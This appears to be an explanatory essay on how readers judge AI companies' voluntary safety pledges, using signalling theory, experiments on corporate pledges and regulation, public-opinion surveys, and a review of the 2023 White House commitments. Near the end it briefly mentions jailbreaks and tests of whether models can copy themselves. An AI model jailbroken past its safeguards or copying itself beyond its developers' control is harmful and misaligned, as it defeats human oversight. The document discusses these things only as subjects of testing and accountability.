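# How stakeholders read the voluntary commitments of AI companies

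## What AI companies publish about themselves, and why readers doubt it

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law requires a company to make. AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, to tell governments what they find, to keep their technology out of certain uses, and in a few cases to stop work if their safety measures fall behind what the models can do. In many places, companies made these promises before there was any law on the same subject.

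AI companies' staff, customers and investors have reason to care whether the companies keep their promises, as do regulators, safety researchers and the public. These stakeholders do not all have the same information. An engineer at the company may know whether a promised test took place, while a customer knows only that the company promised it.

### The documents

The oldest kind of document is the statement of principle, a short text about values and aims. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, committed itself in its 2018 Charter to building AI for the benefit of all humanity. A safety framework is narrower and more technical, and sets out how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Several companies may also sign a joint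 pledge, usually at a government's invitation. Seven AI companies did so at the White House in July 2023, promising, among other things, to have outside experts test their systems before release. The newest kind is the published rulebook for model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes the instructions the company's models should follow and the requests they should refuse.

Different company staff usually write different texts, and safety researchers, lawyers, policy staff and communications staff can all work on one document. Officials also negotiate the wording of joint pledges. The vocabulary varies with the intended readers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 of its research publications, covering 2015 to mid-2025. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 3.8% of the web articles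 and 17.2% of the publications. On its website in 2024, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. The web article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance chief, and the word came from his former job title at Uber. OpenAI therefore writes differently for academics than for everyone else, but word counts can't establish whether it also behaves differently.

### What the reader cannot see

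An AI company knows what it intends and what its staff do all day, but readers have only the document it publishes. Half a century ago, economists analyzed this imbalance in information, using the job market as their example.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be. The employer has to judge by what the applicant can show. This includes traits the applicant cannot change, such as age, and others the applicant can acquire by spending time and money, such as education. Spence called only the second kind "signals", and asked when an employer could learn anything from a signal.

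In his numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the second group studies, so the employer's guess about who is more productive turns out to be right. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would have the same effect. Education makes nobody more productive in this example. It separates the two groups only because it costs them different amounts. If it cost both the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

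A costly signal is an act whose cost only a sincere company can bear. Its opposite is cheap talk, a statement that costs the same whether or not it is sincere. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still change what the listener believes.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a listener can learn something from cheap talk, and can learn more the closer the two sides' interests are. In a standard illustration of the model, a company's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the company always wants readers to think the number is 0.1 higher than it is. Exact claims are useless in this case, because readers will subtract 0.1, the company will anticipate this and add 0.2, and so on without end.

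Coarse claims can still be credible, though. Suppose the company can only call itself "poor" or "good", and readers take "poor" to mean below 0.3 and "good" to mean above it. Their best guesses are then the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A company at 0.25 wants readers to believe 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "poor". A company at 0.35 wants readers to believe 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "good". Neither gains by lying, because two words don't allow a small exaggeration. If companies want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers can no longer trust even these two words.

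Vague wording in a company's documents can be a way to hide information, but when the company and its readers only half trust each other, it may also be the most precise wording that readers could believe.

### A pledge in numbers

If every firm that signs a safety pledge has to keep it, signing can separate sincere firms from insincere ones, as education does in Spence's model. Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to any firm that signs. A sincere firm, meaning one that intends to keep the pledge, already runs most of the tests, so keeping it costs 4. An insincere firm would have to build the testing from nothing and delay its products, which would cost 12. The sincere firm gains 6 by signing, so it signs. The insincere firm would lose 2, so it doesn't.

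All of this depends on somebody being able to check whether firms keep their commitments. If nobody can, both firms sign, but the insincere one does nothing and collects the full 10, which is more than the honest firm gets.

Checking alone does not solve this problem either. Suppose outsiders catch an insincere firm with probability *p*, and the firm then forfeits the 10 but loses nothing more. Its expected gain from signing is 10(1 − *p*), which is above zero unless detection is certain, so it may as well sign. If being caught also brings a further loss of 10, in fines or departing customers, the expected gain becomes 10 − 20*p*, and the firm will not sign once the chance of detection passes one half. Damage to its reputation can supply some of that further loss. Spence set reputation aside because job applicants enter the market too rarely to build one, but AI companies are few and prominent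 and publish year after year, so they would gain a reputation for breaking promises, provided that readers notice the breach.

Real cases will mostly fall somewhere between pledges that perfectly separate sincere firms from insincere ones and pledges that don't separate them at all. Suppose 50 of 100 firms are sincere, a reader can't tell which, and all 50 sign a pledge. If 80% of the insincere firms also sign, 50 of the 90 signers are sincere, so a signature should raise the reader's estimate that a firm is sincere only slightly, from 50% to about 56%. If only 10% of the insincere firms sign, 50 of the 55 signers are sincere, and the estimate should rise to about 91%.

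Readers who start from different places also end in different places, with the same document in front of them:

| Belief in sincerity before the pledge | After it, if all insincere firms sign | If 80% of them sign | If 10% of them sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 24% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 91% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 98% |

Two stakeholders can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree about a pledge. In this model every sincere firm signs, so a refusal reveals more about a firm than a signature does. Real refusals are harder to interpret, because a careful lawyer may advise even a sincere company against promising anything.

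### Promises among rivals

Readers doubt pledges partly because companies have private information, and partly because a company that means what it says today may have reasons to act differently next year. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for a statement of intent. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

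The pledge "We will test our models thoroughly before release" fails the first test, since a company would like the public to believe it whether or not the company plans to keep it. Joint pledges might still pass the second test, but that depends largely on what sort of game the companies are playing.

AI companies may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners no matter what the others do. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, cites an argument by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield that AI developers face this dilemma whenever responsible development costs extra. If they are right, pledges alone cannot stop companies from cutting corners, because each company would break its pledge even if it trusted the others to keep theirs.

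The other candidate is the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both go after the stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the one hunting rabbits gets 8 and the one chasing the stag gets nothing. Here a hunter who trusts the other to go after the stag prefers to do the same. But a hunter who plans on rabbits also wants the other to go after the stag, since 8 is better than 7, so saying "I will hunt stag" proves nothing about the speaker's plans. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin find the argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. They also note that in experiments with moderate stakes, people often treat even a prisoner's dilemma as if it were a stag hunt, cooperating when they expect the other side to. It is not known how far that applies to companies with billions at stake.

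### Companies are not of one mind

So far we have treated an AI company as a single actor with a single plan. Sociologists who study organisations doubt this, which affects what we can conclude when a company breaks a promise.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt policies and departments because society expects them to. A hospital or school gains legitimacy and money from having the proper rules, whether or not they improve its work. Following the rules to the letter would often get in the way of that work, so the organisation lets its daily practice differ from its formal policy, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers in such organisations keep goals vague, leave the details to professionals and make inspection ceremonial. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore figures on cure rates.

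Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders find it hard to judge the product, and gave research and development units as one example. Safety at an AI company fits that description well, because nobody can tell whether a company took enough care over a model as easily as a buyer can tell whether a car starts.

Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Staff may believe in the policy and work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, and Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence this creates is not fraudulent. Outsiders also avoid inspecting the organisation, because doing so would openly question its good faith. Rosenstock makes the related point that people who draft ethical principles may report their own intentions honestly, yet the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. A reader who finds a gap between policy and practice has found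 decoupling, but needs further evidence to show bad faith.

Ethics washing, the harsher charge, means using ethical language to gain reputation or avoid regulation without a matching change in conduct. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes how the word "ethics" became a weapon in support of deregulation and self-regulation. Wilfley and colleagues report significant ethics washing at OpenAI, but their evidence does not support that conclusion. A company that writes "safety" where a philosopher would write "ethics" might be avoiding questions of justice or describing engineering work in engineers' terms. Telling which would require comparing the company's words with its practice, and the three researchers leave that to future work.

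Critics can also make the charge of ethics-washing out of habit. Bietti warns of "ethics bashing", in which critics grow so used to shallow corporate ethics that they trivialise ethics and moral philosophy altogether. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026), a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, worries that criticism of AI can let the rest of us avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody.

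### Why would they want me to think that?

Farrell and Rabin observe that before people believe a statement, they ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Researchers use the term "motive attribution" for a reader's judgement of why a company made a statement, for instance to protect the public or to protect itself. A reader can attribute both kinds of motive at once, thinking that a company truly fears what its models could do and also that it timed the announcement to please investors. This judgement can change how they read the rest of the document. One reader may see a promise of outside testing as a concession, while another sees the same promise as an attempt to talk legislators out of acting.

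In *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* (1990), Ashforth and Gibbs argued that organisations which work hard to appear legitimate risk "protesting too much", so that their audience comes to see them as manipulative. They described three kinds of actor who go wrong: the clumsy actor, who seems heavy-handed or insensitive; the nervous actor, who seems evasive or dogmatic; and the overacting actor, who claims too much or reacts too strongly to faults. Each attempt at repair can raise more suspicion, which leads to another attempt. This is a theoretical argument rather than an experimental result, but it adds a risk that the signalling models leave out, which is that an extra free statement can do harm rather than just fail to help.

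The communication scholars Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen take a kinder view of the gap between words and deeds. Their paper *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) is about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the label under which companies report on their social and environmental conduct. Aspirational talk, in their sense, describes the company that its managers hope to run. They argue that when a company announces ideals it has not met, the difference can itself stimulate improvement.

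The philosopher of language J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances are acts. Saying "I promise", for example, is making a promise. Announcing a policy therefore does something that thinking about one does not. But Austin separated the act of promising from its effect on those who hear it, and Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019) build on that distinction in *Talk-action Dynamics*. The effect of an announcement depends on who takes it up. Employees may quote it at meetings, journalists may ask about it a year later, or everyone may forget it. The three scholars set aside whether the spokesperson was sincere, because outsiders can hardly establish that and the words can have their effect regardless. Rosenstock reaches much the same conclusion from game theory, arguing that nobody can detect an intention.

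The evidence on how often the talk works is thin. Emerald Publishing, an academic publisher, summarises the researcher Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. One executive called public statements a "commitment device". The interviewees produce such statements for a living, so they are likely to think well of them. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, presents scholars as divided on the question and describes how the talk can fail. Managers talk mainly to persuade themselves, and employees notice the contradiction and disengage if the talk continues unchanged.

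### Is a pledge just publicity?

Readers have good reason to doubt what AI companies publish about themselves, and after a few years some might sensibly stop reading it. The company chooses the wording, the date and usually who checks the claims, if anyone does. It benefits from being believed whether or not it deserves to be, and a company that plans to do nothing benefits most, since it avoids the cost of keeping its commitments. It can also mislead without writing anything false, by reporting a test its model passed and leaving out one it failed. Rosenstock notes that this is so normal in business that people seldom call it deception, and that companies switch as it suits them between being a partner in an open conversation and looking after their own interests. A pledge can also weaken the demand for laws.

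This sort of cynicism sustains itself. Farrell and Rabin point out that it is always logically consistent to treat cheap talk as noise. If no reader listens, no company has a reason to say anything meaningful, so the readers were right not to listen. Farrell and Rabin call this the "babbling" outcome and think it absurd between people who share a language and have some interests in common. A company's motive for publishing a commitment is also a poor guide to the commitment's effects. If a company publishes a testing schedule purely for the headlines, its staff and critics can still hold it to the schedule because they have a document to point to.

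It seems fair to start by assuming that a page of values is mere publicity if no one could ever catch the company violating it. That assumption is much less reasonable for a promise that names a test, a date and an outside inspector. Most of the documents fall somewhere in between, and a single safety framework can contain both kinds of statement.

### Looking beyond the promise

Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signalling" for all the ways in which AI developers can show one another, users, regulators and the public that their technology and the way they build it are good for society. A stated commitment is only one of them. Others include agreeing to an independent audit, a score on a fairness test, and silence when readers expected a statement. Readers can draw conclusions from anything a company visibly does, so the company does not decide which of these count.

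Rosenstock looks beyond commitments because every company wants the benefits of making them without having to follow through. That makes commitments the hardest place to look for trustworthiness, and it may be easier to find things that are difficult to fake. Rosenstock illustrates this with examples from biology. A gazelle that spots a predator will sometimes leap high into the air, which only a fit gazelle can do well. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have the same colours. A page of principles is closer to the frog's colours, while letting hostile experts examine a model before launch is closer to the gazelle's leap, since it would hurt a company with something to hide.

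Rosenstock does not test this conceptual framework on any company's record. Rosenstock also warns that once readers start to reward a sign of good conduct, companies have a reason to produce the sign without the conduct, and the sign gradually becomes less informative. Readers who learned a lot from the first outside audits may learn much less once companies have worked out which auditors are friendly.

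## Experiments on how people respond to company pledges

A pledge can have political effects even when nobody can tell whether the company means it. Voters who hear that an industry has promised to restrain itself may stop asking for a law. This is called regulatory preemption by self-regulation, and critics of voluntary commitments often assume it happens.

Researchers can test this claim directly by telling some people about a pledge, telling others nothing, and asking everyone how strongly they support a law. Most of these experiments are about plastic, farming or the climate, so applying their results to AI requires some caution.

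### A modest promise and a strict law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argued that firms can head off strict government regulation by adopting milder rules of their own. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental law, to see how each group would respond to voluntary environmental programmes. In these programmes, firms agree to limit some harm that the law allows. Even fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

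A modest promise could put people off a strict law even if nobody is naive. Suppose an industry does 100 units of harm a year, and a strict law would cut that to 10 but cost the public the equivalent of 50 units in higher prices and enforcement. A voter who weighs the benefit of 90 against the cost of 50 supports the law. Now suppose every firm joins a programme that halves its harm, bringing the total to 50. The law would then remove only 40 more units. If it still costs 50, the same voter opposes it.

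The voter's choice depends heavily on how many firms join. If one firm in ten joins, the harm falls only from 100 to 95, and the law would remove a further 85, so the voter still wants it. With these figures, the voter changes sides once more than 80% of the industry has joined. Real voters disagree about how bad the harm is and what the law would cost, so support across a population would fall gradually as more firms joined. It would still fall furthest when every firm joins, which is the pattern Malhotra and colleagues found.

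This outcome is not as clearly bad as critics tend to assume. In this example, the public bears 10 units of harm and 50 of cost with the law, and 50 units of harm plus the cost of the programme with the programme. If the programme costs less than 10, the public is better off without the law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite economists who similarly argue that self-regulation is cheaper to run. They add that it may also achieve less than government regulation would, and that any benefit depends on firms making a real effort. If the firms sign and do nothing, the harm stays at 100, but the voter thinks it is 50 and opposes a law they would want if they knew the truth.

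### Pledges that made people want a law more

Dana and Nadler, two law professors at Northwestern, considered the opposite possibility. A company that changes its ways may draw attention to a problem that people had not thought about, and they may then decide that it needs a law. In two studies of practices that people disagree about politically, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, they tested whether people became more or less willing to make the practices compulsory after companies adopted them.

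Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found that a company's announcement can moderately increase support for legislation, particularly among conservatives. One plausible reason is that someone who usually expects regulation to hurt business will worry less about it if a business has already adopted the practice. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

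These findings can be reconciled with those of Malhotra and colleagues. If one supermarket chain switches to cage-free eggs, most hens stay in cages, so a law would achieve nearly as much as before. But the switch also shows that a large retailer can afford it. If the whole industry switches, a law would achieve much less. Readers' prior awareness could matter too, because an announcement can draw their attention to a problem only if they had not already noticed it.

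Some companies may even want regulation. Dana and Nadler mention a theory that firms adopt costly standards to bring about regulation that will cost their rivals more. A reader who assumes that every pledge is meant to prevent a law would misread pledges made for this reason.

### Coca-Cola, Walmart and a Swiss referendum

Kim and colleagues, who are also law professors, tested the effect using real company pledges. (The "ESG" in their title stands for environmental, social and governance.) They registered their plans beforehand and ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people in total, aiming for a sample that resembled the US population.

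They thought a pledge could affect support for a law by changing how credible the company seems, how necessary a law seems, how feasible it seems, or how serious the problem seems. Some of these changes would raise support and others would lower it, so they expected little effect overall.

In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. The researchers also told some people that Coca-Cola supported a bottle bill and told others that it opposed one. Under a bottle bill, buyers pay a deposit and get it back when they return the bottle. Both statements were true, because the company has taken different sides in different places. Reading about the pledges made people think Coca-Cola was more moral and more credible. It had no statistically significant effect on their support for the bill, and it did not make Coca-Cola noticeably better at persuading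 them for or against it.

The second experiment gave pledges a better chance to work. It was about neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, because many people have no fixed opinion about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that topic. Participants read real marketing material about Walmart's efforts and an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that they would feel free to oppose it.

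Reading about Walmart raised support for regulation by about 3 points on a 100-point scale when readers were compared with people who had not read about it, and by about 5 points when each participant served as their own comparison. Three points is roughly a seventh of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader would support regulation more than a random non-reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the material had no effect. Kim and colleagues reasonably call this effect too small to matter much.

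Two opposite reactions seem to explain that small number. People who read about Walmart thought it less likely to fight the regulations, and those who thought so tended to support regulation more. They also thought somebody was already fixing the problem, a belief that tended to go with less support. The researchers randomly assigned the reading material but not the beliefs, so it is less certain that the beliefs caused the changes in support.

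Malhotra and colleagues had found that action by a whole industry reduced support for regulation. Kim and colleagues also repeated that test and detected no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant.

This result seriously weakens the idea that pledges reliably turn voters against regulation, though the missing effect has a possible explanation. By the time of the second study, companies were talking about ESG constantly, and Kim and colleagues worried that many people already assumed that firms were taking voluntary action. If the comparison group already assumed this, telling the other group about a voluntary programme would create little difference between them. Repeated corporate promises might therefore have lowered demand for regulation before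 the experiment began. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does suggest that one more pledge would have little effect.

Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who invest in a climate-friendly fund lose interest in climate legislation because they feel they have done their part. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, they recruited a representative sample of 2,051 people and offered some of them the chance to invest in such a fund. Judging by political donations and voting intentions, investing did not reduce people's interest in the law. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), adds a British replication with similar results and concludes that the offer may have slightly increased support for green policies. Donating to a campaign is better evidence of support than answering a survey question, but the participants were doing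 something themselves, which is different from hearing that a company has promised to act.

Taken together, these studies make it unlikely that an ordinary company pledge greatly reduces the public's appetite for a law.

### Officials and activists

Activists and officials are also audiences for company pledges, and they may matter more than the public. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes discouraged them too, and the later experiments on voters do not overturn that finding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether pledges help companies that lobby regulators directly, or whether they persuade activists to campaign for changes at one firm instead of for a law.

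Many activists already press companies directly because they expect Congress to be slow or to do nothing, a shift that Dana and Nadler describe as a turn towards "private politics". Activists helped create private certification systems, which now govern 14% of the world's temperate rainforests and 7% of its fisheries. If a law had no chance of passing, it would be unfair to blame a voluntary agreement for preventing it.

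Officials' responses are harder to judge. A minister might shelve a bill because of the companies' promises without public opinion playing any part. Officials who helped negotiate a joint pledge also have some reason to think well of it. But officials have more information than voters and can ask for more. Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that regulators sometimes demand higher standards from firms that have advertised how green they are, which would make a pledge a risky way to avoid regulation.

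### When the news contradicts the pledge

In all of these experiments, participants heard about a promise but not about what the company did afterward. Outside experiments, people often hear about a promise and then, a year or two later, hear that the company did something else.

In 2009 the marketing researchers Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz published experiments in which participants saw a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of behaviour that conflicted with it. Participants judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the report than when it came after. Perceived hypocrisy then lowered their general opinion of the company, so a statement could leave the company worse off.

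This gives some support to Ashforth and Gibbs's warning that attempts to look legitimate can backfire. If a broken promise harms a company more than silence would have, an early promise is a somewhat better sign of sincerity, but cautious companies also have a reason to promise nothing until a scandal forces them to.

### Who should write the rules for AI?

The most detailed evidence on AI is about who people want to make the rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of options with randomly varied features, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

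Here the options were proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

The purpose of the rules mattered far more than who wrote them. Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12.5 percentage points. Having technology firms develop it lowered that chance by 2.9 points. Adding up the estimates for the whole sample gives the following chances of people choosing each kind of proposal:

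| Purpose and reach of the rules | Governments develop them | Technology firms develop them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, international | 59% | 56% |
| Safety, national | 56% | 53% |
| Innovation, international | 47% | 44% |
| Innovation, national | 44% | 41% |

Respondents preferred safety rules from technology firms to innovation rules from governments. An AI company that publishes a safety framework therefore appears to offer the public much of what it wants. But the proposals in this experiment were for "regulation", and respondents may well have imagined rules that would bind the firms that wrote them. Voluntary commitments are not binding, and the experiment did not measure how much people would mind that.

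The preference for governments is also less reliable than the headline figure suggests, because it grew as people worked through the survey. Compared with the first set of questions, it was 4.0 points stronger in the second set and 2.9 points stronger in the third. The average over all three was 2.9 points, so the preference in the first set must have been only about half a point. Perhaps people needed practice before they noticed who would write the rules, or perhaps many had no real opinion on the matter until they had been asked several times.

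People had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI in the workplace, but they favoured governments by 4.6 points for AI in policing and by 3.4 points for warfare.

Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no statistically significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to private rule-making because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technology. That may be right, but respondents in both countries preferred firms only in the questions about the workplace.

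India may not be much of an exception. The online panel reached few Indians with little education, so the survey company gave some of those it did reach up to 17 times the average weight to compensate. This makes the Indian estimates very imprecise. Without the weights, Indians also showed a significant preference for governments.

The people most likely to read a company's safety framework may also be the least willing to leave safety to companies. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, one of which asked them to identify Anthropic as an AI company, preferred government more strongly than other respondents did. The preference for government was also 8.6 points stronger among respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of the three.

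### None of the above

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. The survey offered not only governments and firms as options but also arrangements in between. It first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% of respondents gave a 6 or higher, and 48% gave a 10.

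They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who picked another option chose one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

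Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people had looked at the whole list and trusted nobody on it. Some may have wanted to choose a non-profit organisation, which an earlier question had mentioned as a possible overseer but the list did not include. The difference matters to companies because people without an opinion might still respond well to a good safety framework, while people who distrust every institution probably won't.

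The answers also varied with people's concerns. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" were about 9% lower, and their odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 23% higher. For each extra point of worry about China leading the world in AI, their odds of choosing private firms were about 11% higher. A company might therefore gain more public support for running its own affairs by talking about China than by talking about safety, though a survey can't show that such talk would change anyone's mind.

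Pledges could also lead to weaker regulation by building trust in the companies. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a representative US survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing down AI development or banning some advanced systems. But a pledge that builds trust may not reduce support for regulation. In the Coca-Cola experiment, pledges improved the company's image but did not change support for the bottle bill. People who trust AI companies may also just be more optimistic about AI, in which case making others trust the companies would not make them oppose regulation.

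### From insecticides to AI models

None of these three AI surveys tested how people respond to reading a particular company's promise. To predict that, we have to start from the environmental experiments and ask what is different about AI.

The small number of companies building the most capable AI models makes preemption more likely. Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when a whole industry took part, which is hard to arrange among thousands of farms or shops. In AI, a joint pledge by seven companies, like the one at the White House in 2023, can look as if it covers the entire industry, and readers may not think of the developers who did not sign.

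It is also harder to tell whether an AI pledge is working than whether there are fewer bottles on a beach. A reader's belief that someone is dealing with the problem will therefore depend more on the company's word. In the earlier example, the reader would struggle to know whether the remaining harm is 50 or still 100.

A company's behaviour towards the law itself could matter even more. The Walmart material seems to have had little overall effect because two reactions roughly cancelled out: people thought Walmart would not fight the regulations, which increased support for them, but also that it had the problem under control, which reduced support. If the same reactions apply to AI, a company that publishes a safety framework while openly opposing a safety bill is the most likely to reduce support for a law, because readers have no reason to think it will accept regulation but some may still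 believe it has the problem under control. A company that publishes a framework and also asks for legislation would probably increase support.

Other differences suggest that AI pledges could increase support for regulation. People learn little new about plastic from a promise to recycle bottles, but when a company promises to check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, they learn that the company thinks it might. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a serious risk are more in favour of regulating it and want rules that put safety first. A frightening pledge could therefore increase demand for a law even if readers think the company is sincere. A promise of testing also suggests that testing is possible, which makes it harder to argue that a law requiring it would be unworkable.

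Predictions from these experiments are less certain because participants typically answer soon after reading the pledge, when it is fresh in their minds and nothing has happened to contradict it. An AI company's pledge may stay on its website for years while the models improve, competitors catch up and reporters investigate. Readers' opinions by then will depend on what the company has done since.

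## The 2023 White House commitments and the attempt to score them

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop AI. These were the first major commitments leading AI companies had made to a government. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Enough time has passed to compare the commitments with what the companies did.

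The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Nobody set up a way to monitor them, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so on a strict reading, a company that never built a more powerful model than its rivals had promised very little. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best existing model.

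### What the companies promised

The White House announced the deal in a 2023 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and set out the details in a three-page document. The deal involves two technical terms. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it could do and how its safeguards fail. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

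| Promise | What an outsider could check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models before release, with staff and independent experts | Whether outside experts took part, and which dangers they looked for | How much testing is enough |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether the company joined a body set up for this | What it must share, since it need only "work toward" sharing |
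| Protect the weights of unreleased models | Very little, without access to the company | What counts as an "appropriately secure environment" |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward programme exists | Which flaws qualify |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Whether the company's output carries a mark | How "robust" the mark must be |
| Report what models can and cannot do, and their proper uses | Whether the reports exist | How detailed they must be |
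| Research harms to society, and protect privacy and children | Whether the company publishes such research | What counts as "empowering trust and safety teams" |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | Whether such projects exist | How much support is enough |

Most of the checkable parts concern whether something exists. An outsider can find out that a company pays people who report flaws, but the company may pay for so few kinds of flaw that the programme achieves little. The promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse, gives outsiders almost no information, since no company would announce that it planned to weaken them.

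### The first reactions

The White House presented the pledge as an interim measure. In the fact sheet, officials called it a "critical step" and announced that they were also drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. President Biden issued the order, but President Trump later rescinded it. The pledge outlasted the order, and Congress passed no general AI law in the meantime.

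Outside experts were more sceptical from the start. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) quoted some who distrusted the companies' involvement and warned that the agreement lacked enforcement power.

In August 2023 the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans about the pledge. Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reports that most people supported the commitments, but many did not trust the companies to develop AI responsibly. Two in three said that AI products made them nervous. Most wanted the agreements to be more than voluntary, although they also doubted that the federal government could regulate AI. Most also thought the promises made a better future with AI more likely.

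These answers can be consistent, since someone can be glad that a company has promised to test its models and still want a law in case it doesn't. The poll had no comparison group that knew nothing of the pledge, so it cannot show whether the pledge weakened demand for regulation. A majority still favoured binding rules, which fits the small effects that Kim and colleagues found with Walmart and Coca-Cola.

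### The first anniversary

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and all except Inflection answered. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a summary of her article, describes "some welcome progress, with big caveats". Companies were doing more red-teaming and putting watermarks on AI-generated content. Heikkilä found less evidence that they were sharing information, rewarding outside reports of flaws or reporting publicly on their models. It was also unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

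Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was harsher, perhaps because it relied more on the companies' critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most of them were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for reports of some flaws in their AI systems, but not of jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model ignore its safeguards. The pledge was vague enough that these programmes arguably complied.

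Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the pledge names. Meta replied that it did not test for this specifically but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor to self-copying. A reader could fairly call that either a partial fulfilment or a broken promise, because the pledge only requires companies to give the danger "significant attention".

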